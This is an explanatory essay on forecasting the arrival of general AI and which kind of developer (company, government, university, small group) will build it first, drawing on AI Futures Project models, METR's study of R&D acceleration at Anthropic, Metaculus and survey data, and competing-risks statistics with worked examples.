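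If the doubling continued at that rate, AI would be able to do a month of a person's full-time work in early 2028 and a hundred years of it in autumn 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure whether automating a company's programming would require a task length of one month or a hundred years. The choice between them moves the date by four and a half years. The measurements have also become very noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

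The model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI project's entire programming staff. Growth in task lengths slows if the supply of chips, money or staff grows more slowly, and speeds up as AI begins to help with research. The modellers also assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before. They argue that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which a steady exponential never reaches. Without this assumption, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

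In the second stage, AI improves at what the modellers call research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The third stage ends with superintelligence. Its length depends mainly on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose AI takes six months to double the factor by which it speeds up research. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten take 13 years. The AI Futures Project's earlier model used a ratio of roughly 0.7. The December model has a median ratio of 1.2 when only research taste improves, but in 38% of its simulations the doublings speed up.

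Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2085.

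These dates were much later than those of the model behind *AI 2027*. For a somewhat more demanding programming milestone, the central run moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from the modellers' much lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate programming. The old model had a bug and also didn't allow for improvements becoming harder to find.

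The dates began to move earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added a second starting point, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 9 in about 25 months, making programmers ten times as fast. With this method, forecasters don't have to guess which task length is long enough, but they need reliable measurements of the speed-up.

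### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR reported a similar measurement in November, but for a whole company's progress instead of its programmers' speed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

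METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, they could be consistent with a company-wide speed-up of about two. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of computers. Making people 12 times as fast at the other half would make the whole project only 1.85 times as fast, and the speed-up could not exceed 2 however fast they worked. Better research taste could raise this limit by getting more out of each experiment.

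METR's estimate should be treated with caution because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

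The result does not look like wishful thinking by METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi adds that the data on unreleased models were important, because the public models alone could still have reflected a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

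### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later largely because it was built on the assumption that AI would help little at this stage, and METR's evidence counted directly against that.

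They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each benchmark point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
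| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone cause an explosion | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second forecast is the relevant one for the Less Wrong reader's question, because a machine could replace AI researchers and still be unable to do many other kinds of cognitive work.

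The table is less impressive than it looks, since several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. Filtering the model to fit a surprising observation is also risky, because it assumes that the model is right and that the world is following one of its rarer paths. The observation had a probability below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, so the model may well be wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible errors without reaching a firm conclusion, and said that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

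Ajeya Cotra's estimates have moved in the same direction. Her 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median date of 2050 for AI with as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

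### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its measure, log-perplexity, is lower when the model predicts better. The reported values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

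Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This seems to strongly support the AI Futures Project's new dates, which the project had announced two weeks earlier without these data.

This is weaker support than METR's study of Anthropic, because the improvement has a plausible explanation that has little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of ordinary human research at once in a model from around March 2026. The change looks much smaller if the improvement is spread over those two years too. If log-perplexity fell at the slower rate for two years and the faster one for nine months,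 it fell by about 0.06 a year on average, less than three times the earlier rate. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing power, and automation only in part.

Pretraining loss is also a poor measure of overall progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training after the pretraining stage, so a sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. thezvi also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

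### The case for later dates

Some researchers who have seen this evidence expect general AI later. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* and held on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates are for different milestones, so they can't be combined into a single probability distribution.

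The best evidence for a date like Erdil's comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of task length with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks were messier than benchmark tasks, and AI could complete only much shorter ones. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply.

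A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay general AI by only a few doublings, but a widening gap would mean that the benchmark trend has the wrong slope. Naam blames the way evaluators choose tasks. A computer has to be able to mark the answer, which rules out jobs where the goal changes halfway through or colleagues disagree about whether the result is good. METR's index for Anthropic has a similar weakness. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the slow growth at OpenAI doesn't refute the fast progress that METR found at Anthropic.

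The recent acceleration may also fade. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the faster growth in task lengths since 2024 probably came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They could not keep increasing it at that pace once it took up most of their computing power. If the jump in pretraining came from catching up on delayed work, that too can happen only once. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI assistance may already have provided much of the speed-up it can.

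### Which assumptions separate the dates

To see how much the arrival date depends on whether the speed-up lasts, suppose general AI would arrive 5, 10 or 25 years after the start of 2027 at the pace of progress before October 2025. The table gives the year of arrival if progress returns to that pace, stays at 1.9 times that pace, or starts at 1.9 times and then doubles in speed every year.

| Distance at the old pace | Old pace returns | Steady 1.9 times | Pace doubles yearly |
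|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 10 years | 2037 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 25 years | 2052 | 2040 | 2030 |

If two people disagree about the distance by twenty years of progress at the old pace, their dates will be only two years apart if the pace keeps doubling, but twenty years apart if the old pace returns. This is why forecasters argue so much about experiments and computing power. A shortage of either would hold progress near the middle column, while AI with good enough research taste could push it towards the last.

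The gap between Lifland and colleagues' forecast and Erdil's depends on the milestone and on how well benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. Erdil's median is for full automation, while Lifland and colleagues' most confident forecast is for a machine that can do AI research. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so an agreement that succeeded in slowing it would delay the date without showing that the model was wrong. Davidson's 8% differs because he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come, which is nearly all that has moved the other forecasts since 2021.

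None of these models predicts what kind of developer will build general AI first. The inputs that Rayhawk and colleagues describe for The Uncertain Future do not include who does the research. Davidson counts researchers across the whole field and computing power in the largest systems, whoever owns them. The AI Futures Model comes closest, because it tracks the staff and computing power of one leading project, but company ownership of that project is an assumption, so the model's dates aren't evidence that a company will get there first. Dating a military project would require rerunning the model with estimates of that project's computers and staff, and a government would keep much of that information secret.

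## Dividing one forecast among several kinds of developer

The Less Wrong reader wanted a range of dates for each kind of developer. The few surveys that ask who will build the first general AI ask about the date separately. Combining the two answers requires mathematics that medical statisticians use for patients who may die of any of several causes.

### The Oxford survey of 2011

On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, polled attendees at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Most respondents were philosophers, computer scientists or AI researchers. On average, respondents rated their earlier thinking about the subject as close to a minor research focus.

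The milestone was "human-level machine intelligence", a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is almost the same as general AI and easier to reach than AI Impacts' HLMI, which has the same initials. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress.

| Chance that it has arrived | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer |
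|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The latest answers exclude "never", although two people's answers implied that the milestone was impossible and another three put the chance of ever reaching it somewhere between 50% and 90%. The respondents agreed fairly well about the early dates, where the quartiles are ten years apart, but hardly at all about the late ones, where the quartiles are 150 years apart. Vassar's two dates from 2009 fit this pattern. His early one is close to the median here, but he was more than 85% sure by 2080, while the median respondent didn't reach 90% until 2150.

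Sandberg and Bostrom next asked what type of organisation would be first, assuming the development was possible. Respondents gave a probability for each of six types: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". Industry, academia and the military or government received the highest probabilities, and the differences among those three were not statistically significant.

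With 35 respondents, only a large difference would have been significant. Suppose the difference between each person's figures for industry and academia had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference would then be 30/√35, or about 5 points, and the test would often miss a true difference of less than 10 points. The survey results therefore don't justify ranking the three leading types or concluding that they were level.

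Under "other", people listed the finance industry, an unknown or unattributable source, something bacterial in the environment, and a narrow AI project producing general AI by accident. The last is what the reader called "unplanned evolution". It had no category of its own, so anyone who didn't think of it unprompted assigned it no probability.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat these results very cautiously. The group was small and self-selected, some participants came with others who presumably shared their views, and the questionnaire was simple. Sandberg, posting as Anders3, was blunter in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), writing that the study didn't prove anything in particular.

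Even a large, representative sample would not have shown how likely each kind of developer is to be first by a given date, because the form asked about dates and developers separately. Suppose two respondents, Fatima and Georg, fill in the form identically. Both are sure that general AI will come eventually, put even odds on it coming by 2050, and give governments a 25% chance of being first. Fatima thinks that governments have the same chance whenever it comes, so her probability of a government getting there first by 2050 is 12.5%. Georg thinks that governments have a 50% chance of being first if it comes after 2050 but that none will try before then, so his probability is zero.

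Sandberg and Bostrom looked for correlations between every pair of answers. Three remained significant after a correction for the number of pairs, and none of them linked a date to a developer. But in a sample this small, a correlation had to exceed about 0.56 to remain significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. A correlation would also show only whether people who expect general AI early favour different developers from people who expect it late, not whether any one person thinks the likely developer depends on the date.

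### Later forecasts of who will be first

Most of the later figures come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In November 2021, Metaculus asked whether a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI, and 125 forecasters gave a pooled answer of 89%. On a parallel question, forecasters gave a government project 10%, with a range from 6% to 15%. On another, written by the user MaxR, 92 people gave universities 4%. At that time, the site also showed 10% for a non-profit corporation.

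Those four answers add up to 113%. The categories overlap a little, since many universities are non-profits and a non-profit can own a company. Each question also has its own group of forecasters, and nobody has to make the answers consistent. Asking about all the types together helped only partly. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) lists six types, and the total still comes to 106%. ("Transformative" usually means having an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.)

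| Type | Separate questions on AGI | Joint question on transformative AI | Joint question, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | 89% | 76% | 72% |
| Government | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Non-profit | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Open-source community | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| University | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Other | not asked | 1% | 1% |

Companies have moved far ahead of universities in the forecasts since 2011, although the earlier and later forecasters were different people. None of these questions lists accidental development as an option, so anyone who expects it must count it under "other" or under the organisation that has the accident. More recently, Metaculus users have been forecasting individual companies' chances. When 61 people had answered *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), the pooled figures were 34.6% for Alphabet, Google's parent company,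 21.2% for OpenAI and 18.2% for Anthropic. In later Metaculus figures, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and "other" was at 10.5%.

Far more people forecast when general AI will arrive than who will build it. In a 2026 Metaculus listing, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI would be announced, with a median of November 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Only 129 had forecast whether a company would be first, and 97 whether a government would. Anyone who wants a date for a government project has to work it out from separate answers by different people.

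A more careful estimate comes from a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours on the question online. The milestone was an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast. Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States would reach it first, by the end of 2035, and gave an average probability of 34% that the US government would lead the project, meaning that it would decide when to start and stop development and also acquire the finished system. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

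Each participant also gave a 90% confidence interval for the probability that a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would give. These intervals averaged 11% to 61%. They are ranges of probabilities, so they don't provide dates. On average, the intervals were slightly wider at the end of the workshop than at the start, and participants' first estimates were very good predictors of their last ones.

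The 34% assumes that an American project reaches this milestone first, by 2035. If the chance of that is 60%, the chance that a US government project is first by then is about 20%. The share may well be different after 2035, and other countries' governments would need separate estimates. Four of the eleven participants argued that the probability of a government being first depends on the date, because the system could arrive within a few years, too soon for a slow-moving government to have set up a project.

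The 2009 survey of AGI-09 conference participants also mentioned types of developer, but according to AI Impacts it asked how likely a bad outcome would be if each type developed AGI first, not which type was likely to be first.

### Competing risks

Doctors face a similar problem when they study a patient with heart failure, who may die of heart disease or of something else. Death from cancer rules out a later death from heart disease, so statisticians call it a competing risk. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. The idea also applies to events that aren't fatal if the question is which comes first. If a company builds the first general AI, a university can still build a later one, but the company's success has ruled out the university being first.

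The calculation starts with a hazard for each type of developer. The hazard h_k(t) is the rate at which type k reaches general AI at time t, given that nobody has reached it before. Over a very short time dt, the chance that type k gets there is h_k(t) dt. The hazards of all the types add up to the total hazard:

h(t) = h_1(t) + h_2(t) + … + h_n(t)

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that nobody has built general AI by time t. It shrinks according to the total hazard:

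S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

For type k to be first at time u, nobody may have succeeded before u, which has probability S(u), and type k must then succeed, which happens at rate h_k(u). Adding this up over every moment until t gives the cumulative incidence, the probability that type k is first and gets there by t:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du

The cumulative incidences of all the types add up to 1 − S(t), the chance that general AI exists by t. A single type's curve normally levels off below 100%, because another type may be first. The level it approaches, F_k(∞), is the probability that type k is ever first. If type k is first, the chance that it got there by t is F_k(t) / F_k(∞). The 10/50/90 dates for that type are the dates when this ratio reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

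Suppose the yearly hazards are 0.05 for companies, 0.02 for governments, 0.005 for universities and 0.005 for an accident, and that they never change. The figures are invented. The total is 0.08 a year, which means a 7.7% chance of arrival in the first year, since the hazard acts continuously on a slowly shrinking probability. With constant hazards the integral is easy:

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − e^(−ht))

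| First developer | Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.05 | 34.4% | 49.9% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Government | 0.02 | 13.8% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 25% |
| University | 0.005 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| Nobody on purpose | 0.005 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| Any | 0.08 | 55.1% | 79.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

The median arrival time is ln 2 / 0.08, or 8.7 years, and the 80% interval runs from 1.3 to 28.8 years. Both are the same whichever type of developer is first. A university is a tenth as likely as a company to be first, but if it is, we should expect it to get there just as early.

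Imagining a simulation helps explain this surprising result. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend thinking of the process in two steps: a computer draws the date of the event using the total hazard, then draws the type with probabilities proportional to the hazards on that date. Here those proportions never change, so the type doesn't depend on the date. Universities work slowly, but in the simulated histories where they would have taken a century, another kind of developer has nearly always finished first.

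### What a date for one developer can mean

A university working alone, with the same hazard of 0.005 and no rivals, would have a median of 139 years, compared with 35 years for a government alone and 14 for a company alone. So "How soon will a university build the first general AI?" has at least two sensible answers. It is 8.7 years if the question means the time to the first general AI given that a university builds it, and 139 years if it means the time universities would need by themselves. There is no year by which the chance that a university has been first reaches 50%, because that probability never rises above 6.25%.

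People preparing for each kind of developer need the 8.7-year median. A safety team that waited decades to talk to universities because universities are slow would be misreading the forecast. The time a developer would take if it were the only one matters for questions such as what would happen if a law stopped every company. In that case, if the other three hazards stayed the same, the median would rise from 8.7 to 23 years.

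Confusing the two produces probabilities that are too high. On its own, a company would have a 92% chance of success within fifty years, a government 63%, and a university or an accident 22% each, which adds up to 199%. Doctors make the same mistake with patients. When Austin and colleagues estimated the chance that patients hospitalized with heart failure would die of cardiovascular disease within five years, the method that ignores competing risks gave 43.0%, compared with a cumulative incidence of 36.8%.

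A forecaster also can't judge one type's chance of being first from its hazard alone. Suppose a law halved the companies' hazard to 0.025 and lowered the universities' from 0.005 to 0.004. Universities would be less likely to succeed in any year that began without general AI, but their chance of ever being first would rise from 6.25% to 7.4%, because the law would slow their main rival more. Their chance of being first within ten years would still fall, from 3.4% to 3.1%. Allignol and colleagues warn that such cases, in which two hazards move in the same direction by different amounts, are the hardest to interpret.

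### A government that starts late

If the hazards are constant, which type of developer builds the AI doesn't depend on when it is built, as Fatima believes. Georg's view can be right only if the hazards change over time. For example, governments might do nothing for five years and then begin a very large project with a hazard of 0.10, while all the other types together have a hazard of 0.06 throughout.

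The chance that nobody has succeeded by the time the government project begins is e^(−0.06 × 5), or 74%. From then on, the total hazard is 0.16, and the government's share is 0.10/0.16, or 62.5%. Its overall chance of being first is therefore 62.5% of 74%, or 46%.

| First developer | Probability | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 46% | 5.7 years | 9.3 years | 19.4 years |
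| Any other type | 54% | 0.9 years | 5.2 years | 15.3 years |
| Whoever is first | 100% | 1.8 years | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |

The dates in each of the first two rows apply if the developer in that row is first. The reader asked in 2009 for this kind of answer, with a separate interval for each originator and the chance that it is the originator. These dates can't be worked out from the answers to a survey like the Oxford one. Somebody who knew only that governments had a 46% chance of being first, and that general AI had a 26% chance of arriving within five years, might multiply the two and give governments a 12% chance of being first within that time, when the correct figure is zero.

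The workshop participants who thought a government would be too slow had something like this in mind. If the other types' hazard doubles to 0.12, perhaps because AI has begun to speed up companies' research, and the government's plans don't change, the government's chance of being first falls from 46% to 25%. In the cases where it is still first, its median date moves up from 9.3 years to 8.2, because a government that takes longer now usually loses. The expected date of a government AI could therefore be reported as a year earlier entirely because of progress at companies.

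Forecasters have tried to date the start of such a project. The 2026 Metaculus listing has a median of February 2028 for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project" towards AGI, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. The median for general AI was less than three years later. If both medians were right, a government would have little time to catch up unless it took over companies' existing work.

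Survey organisers could collect this information without hazards or integrals by asking for the chance of arrival in each of a few periods and each type of developer's share of arrivals in each period. Suppose a respondent gives 30% to the years up to 2030, 40% to the following decade and 30% to later years, and thinks governments would account for 5%, 30% and 50% of arrivals in those periods. Governments then have a 28.5% chance of being first, of which 13.5 points fall before the end of 2040. If a government is first, the median date is therefore soon after 2040. This method takes six numbers for one type of developer and three more for each additional type.

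### When nobody knows the hazards

Medical researchers estimate hazards by counting events. In the placebo group of the trial that Allignol and colleagues use as their example, 243 of 636 dialysis patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from cardiac causes, and another 129 died of something else first. AI has only one history, and by nearly all the definitions used so far, general AI has not yet arrived, so forecasters must rely on judgement to estimate the hazard for each type of developer.

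Uncertainty about the hazards can link the developer to the date even if the hazards are constant. Suppose a forecaster, Hana, considers only companies and universities, and thinks it equally likely that today's methods are enough for general AI and that something fundamental is missing. If today's methods are enough, companies have a hazard of 0.18 and universities 0.02. If something is missing, each has a hazard of 0.01, since universities are as good as companies at finding new ideas.

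Within either situation, the date would not help predict who is first. But Hana doesn't know which situation she is in, so she should give a median of 6.2 years if a company is first and about 26 years if a university is. Universities have a 30% chance overall of being first, and 25 of those 30 points come from the situation in which something is missing and everybody is slow. Learning that a university would be first would therefore be strong evidence that general AI was far away.

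All four medians are therefore 8.7 years only if the forecaster knows the hazards exactly. A forecaster who is unsure of the hazards and thinks some developers do better in slow worlds, as Vassar thought brain-inspired methods would, should give those developers later dates.

### Shared ideas and copying

The figure of 139 years for a university working alone also assumes that its hazard would stay the same if its rivals disappeared. Suppose that universities get all their useful ideas from papers that companies publish. Their hazard could still be 0.005, and every figure in the first table could still be right, but without companies they would never succeed. If their ideas were entirely their own, the 139-year figure would be correct. Even if history ran thousands of times, we could not tell these two cases apart by recording which type of developer won and when.

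Allignol and colleagues object to a common way of setting up competing risks, in which each cause has its own hidden date and the event happens on the earliest one. Researchers see only the earliest date, so in general they can't work out how the hidden dates depend on one another. Cumulative incidence doesn't need the hidden dates, so a forecaster can use it to say when a university would be first, given the world as it is, without committing to what would happen in a world without companies. Predicting the effect of banning one kind of developer requires evidence about who learns from whom.

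A widely publicized breakthrough raises the hazards for several kinds of developer at once. A forecaster can allow for this by treating the breakthrough as a separate event with its own date. Every hazard is low until that date and higher afterward, though perhaps not by the same factor. For example, if the breakthrough makes computing power less important, universities gain more than companies do. A forecaster who keeps the old proportions after such a change will get the shares wrong even if the overall date is right.

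Before the milestone, an army with no serious project may catch up with a company by stealing its nearly finished model. Copying after the milestone affects the forecast less than it affects how much the forecast matters. Cumulative incidence counts only the first arrival, so if a company finishes a week before its model leaks to three governments, the company counts as the developer, even though four organisations soon have the system.

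### Races

Economists use the same mathematics for firms competing to patent an invention. The notes *Loury (1979)* describe a model in which each firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its constant hazard of finishing. The firm that finishes first takes the whole prize. Apart from the investment decision, the model is the same as the first example, with firms in place of types of developer.

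If two laboratories have the same constant hazard, they have the same chance of success tomorrow, even if one has worked for twenty years and the other opened this morning. Doraszelski (2003) points out that in such models the knowledge firms have built up makes no difference to their current research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* makes the stronger objection that these contests aren't races at all, since "no firm can ever pull ahead".

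Dividing the work into stages lets a forecast account for one developer's lead. Suppose general AI requires two breakthroughs, two laboratories each find the next one they need at the same constant rate, and neither can use the other's discoveries. If one laboratory already has the first breakthrough, the other can win only by finding two before the leader finds one. The chance of that is ½ × ½, or one in four, so the leader has a three in four chance of winning. A forecaster who instead gave both laboratories the same constant hazard of building general AI, because they work equally fast, would put the leader's chance at one half.

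Treating the four hazards as fixed inputs also ignores how developers react to one another. In the first example, a government alarmed by the companies' progress might double its hazard from 0.02 to 0.04. Its chance of being first would then rise from 25% to 40%, and the median time to general AI would fall from 8.7 to 6.9 years. If the companies sped up in response, the median would fall further.

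*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the reaction directly for two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A country's chance of winning depends on its lead, on how uncertain the technology is, and on the boost it gets from racing. The model uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns an advantage of any size into a probability. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both countries paused, and the boost from racing equals the leader's existing advantage. On a standard logistic curve, the leader's chance then rises to 88% if it alone races and falls to 50% if only the other country does.

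Greater uncertainty about the technology brings the odds closer to even, but when there is very little, the slightest lead decides the result. Racing also affects whether the winner keeps control. The modellers assume that a country which wins by racing avoids a catastrophe 85% of the time, and they allow for losing control to do more harm than winning does good. If both governments understand this, each may have a selfish reason to pause, which would lower hazards that a forecaster might otherwise expect to rise. The model gives each country's chance of winning, but no dates.

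### Projects that change hands

A project may begin under one type of developer and finish under another. Suppose that in the first example governments take over one in five of the company projects that were about to succeed, without delaying them. If the developer is defined as whoever is in charge when the project reaches the milestone, the companies' share falls from 62.5% to 50% and the governments' share rises from 25% to 37.5%, but the forecast dates stay the same.

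Forecasters disagree about how likely nationalisation is. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop gave 34% to government-led projects of all kinds, including 4% to a US takeover midway through a project. On Metaculus, 69 people gave 12% to the first AGI coming from a nationalised organisation, slightly more than the 10% that a separate question gave to a government project of any kind. A nationalised laboratory would normally count as a government project, so a forecaster who gave both numbers would be inconsistent, but the two questions had different participants.

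The category a project falls into can depend on when a government takes it over. Three workshop participants thought the US government was more likely to acquire the system after somebody had built it, once its strategic importance was obvious. By the workshop's definition, that would count as private development, however soon the acquisition followed. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point in 2011, after a respondent remarked that military and government AI draws on industry and academia. They presumed that states would quickly take control of any breakthrough that looked strategically important. If so, a correct forecast of who builds the first general AI could still be a poor guide to who ends up controlling it.

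## Universities, small groups and companies

Around 2009, many people on Less Wrong thought a few researchers with the right theory could beat Google to general AI. Yudkowsky ranked start-ups first and academics second, and expected any Friendly AI to come from a small group. Others thought general AI would need thousands of people and a lot of money, like most large technologies. The two sides disagreed about how much a project's yearly chance of success grows with its staff and budget.

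### The lone-genius debate

Yudkowsky made the case for small groups in a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 Less Wrong post, quotes him. He said we know that building a star would be hard because somebody would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind feels very hard because nobody knows how to do it, he argued, but the problem may only be confusing, and the work left after somebody clears up the confusion could be small. He thought progress depended much less on extra staff and computers than on finding bright researchers and leaving them alone, without asking for results every two years to justify a grant.

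He also argued from the history of science. As far as he could tell, the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were vastly more scientists. One possible reason is that some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, which would delay a large laboratory as much as a small one. According to the 2013 post, doubling the number of researchers does rarely double the speed of progress, but a better explanation is that problems get harder once scientists have solved the easy ones. If so, the extra scientists were useful, and a small group facing the same problems without them would fall behind.

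The post mainly argues that people give individuals too much credit. The atomic bomb, which some people believe Einstein invented, took decades of further physics and a project of more than 100,000 people. Nobel committees increasingly share prizes among several winners, and the single-author scientific paper has almost disappeared. One commenter replied that mathematics still depends on lone geniuses more than science does, which would help small groups if general AI turned out to be a mathematical problem. A later post, *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius*, defends the individual and opens with John Steinbeck's view that a group can build on a creation but never invents anything. Even if Steinbeck was right, a forecast about developers has to predict who will finish first, and that might still be a group.

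Luke Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's own organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he suspected the easiest route to general AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem" and build what he called a Kludge AI. He argued that evolution had produced general intelligence without any philosophical insight, from specialised modules, general learning algorithms and a lot of computation. He thought that Google, China, Goldman Sachs or the US National Security Agency might well succeed this way with the computers and researchers of about 2048. MIRI hoped to build general AI earlier through better philosophy, a skill he thought such organisations weren't hiring for. He also thought a Kludge AI was very unlikely to be Friendly.

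Small groups could do well even without geniuses. Suppose a project's hazard grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. When λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the hazard, and when it is 0, extra staff add nothing. Suppose also that one company has a thousand researchers and another thousand work in a hundred separate groups of ten. If λ is 0.5, the company's hazard is ten times that of a single group, but the hundred groups together have ten times the company's hazard, so one of the groups finishes first in ten cases out of eleven. This requires only that large projects use their people inefficiently and that the small ones try different ideas.

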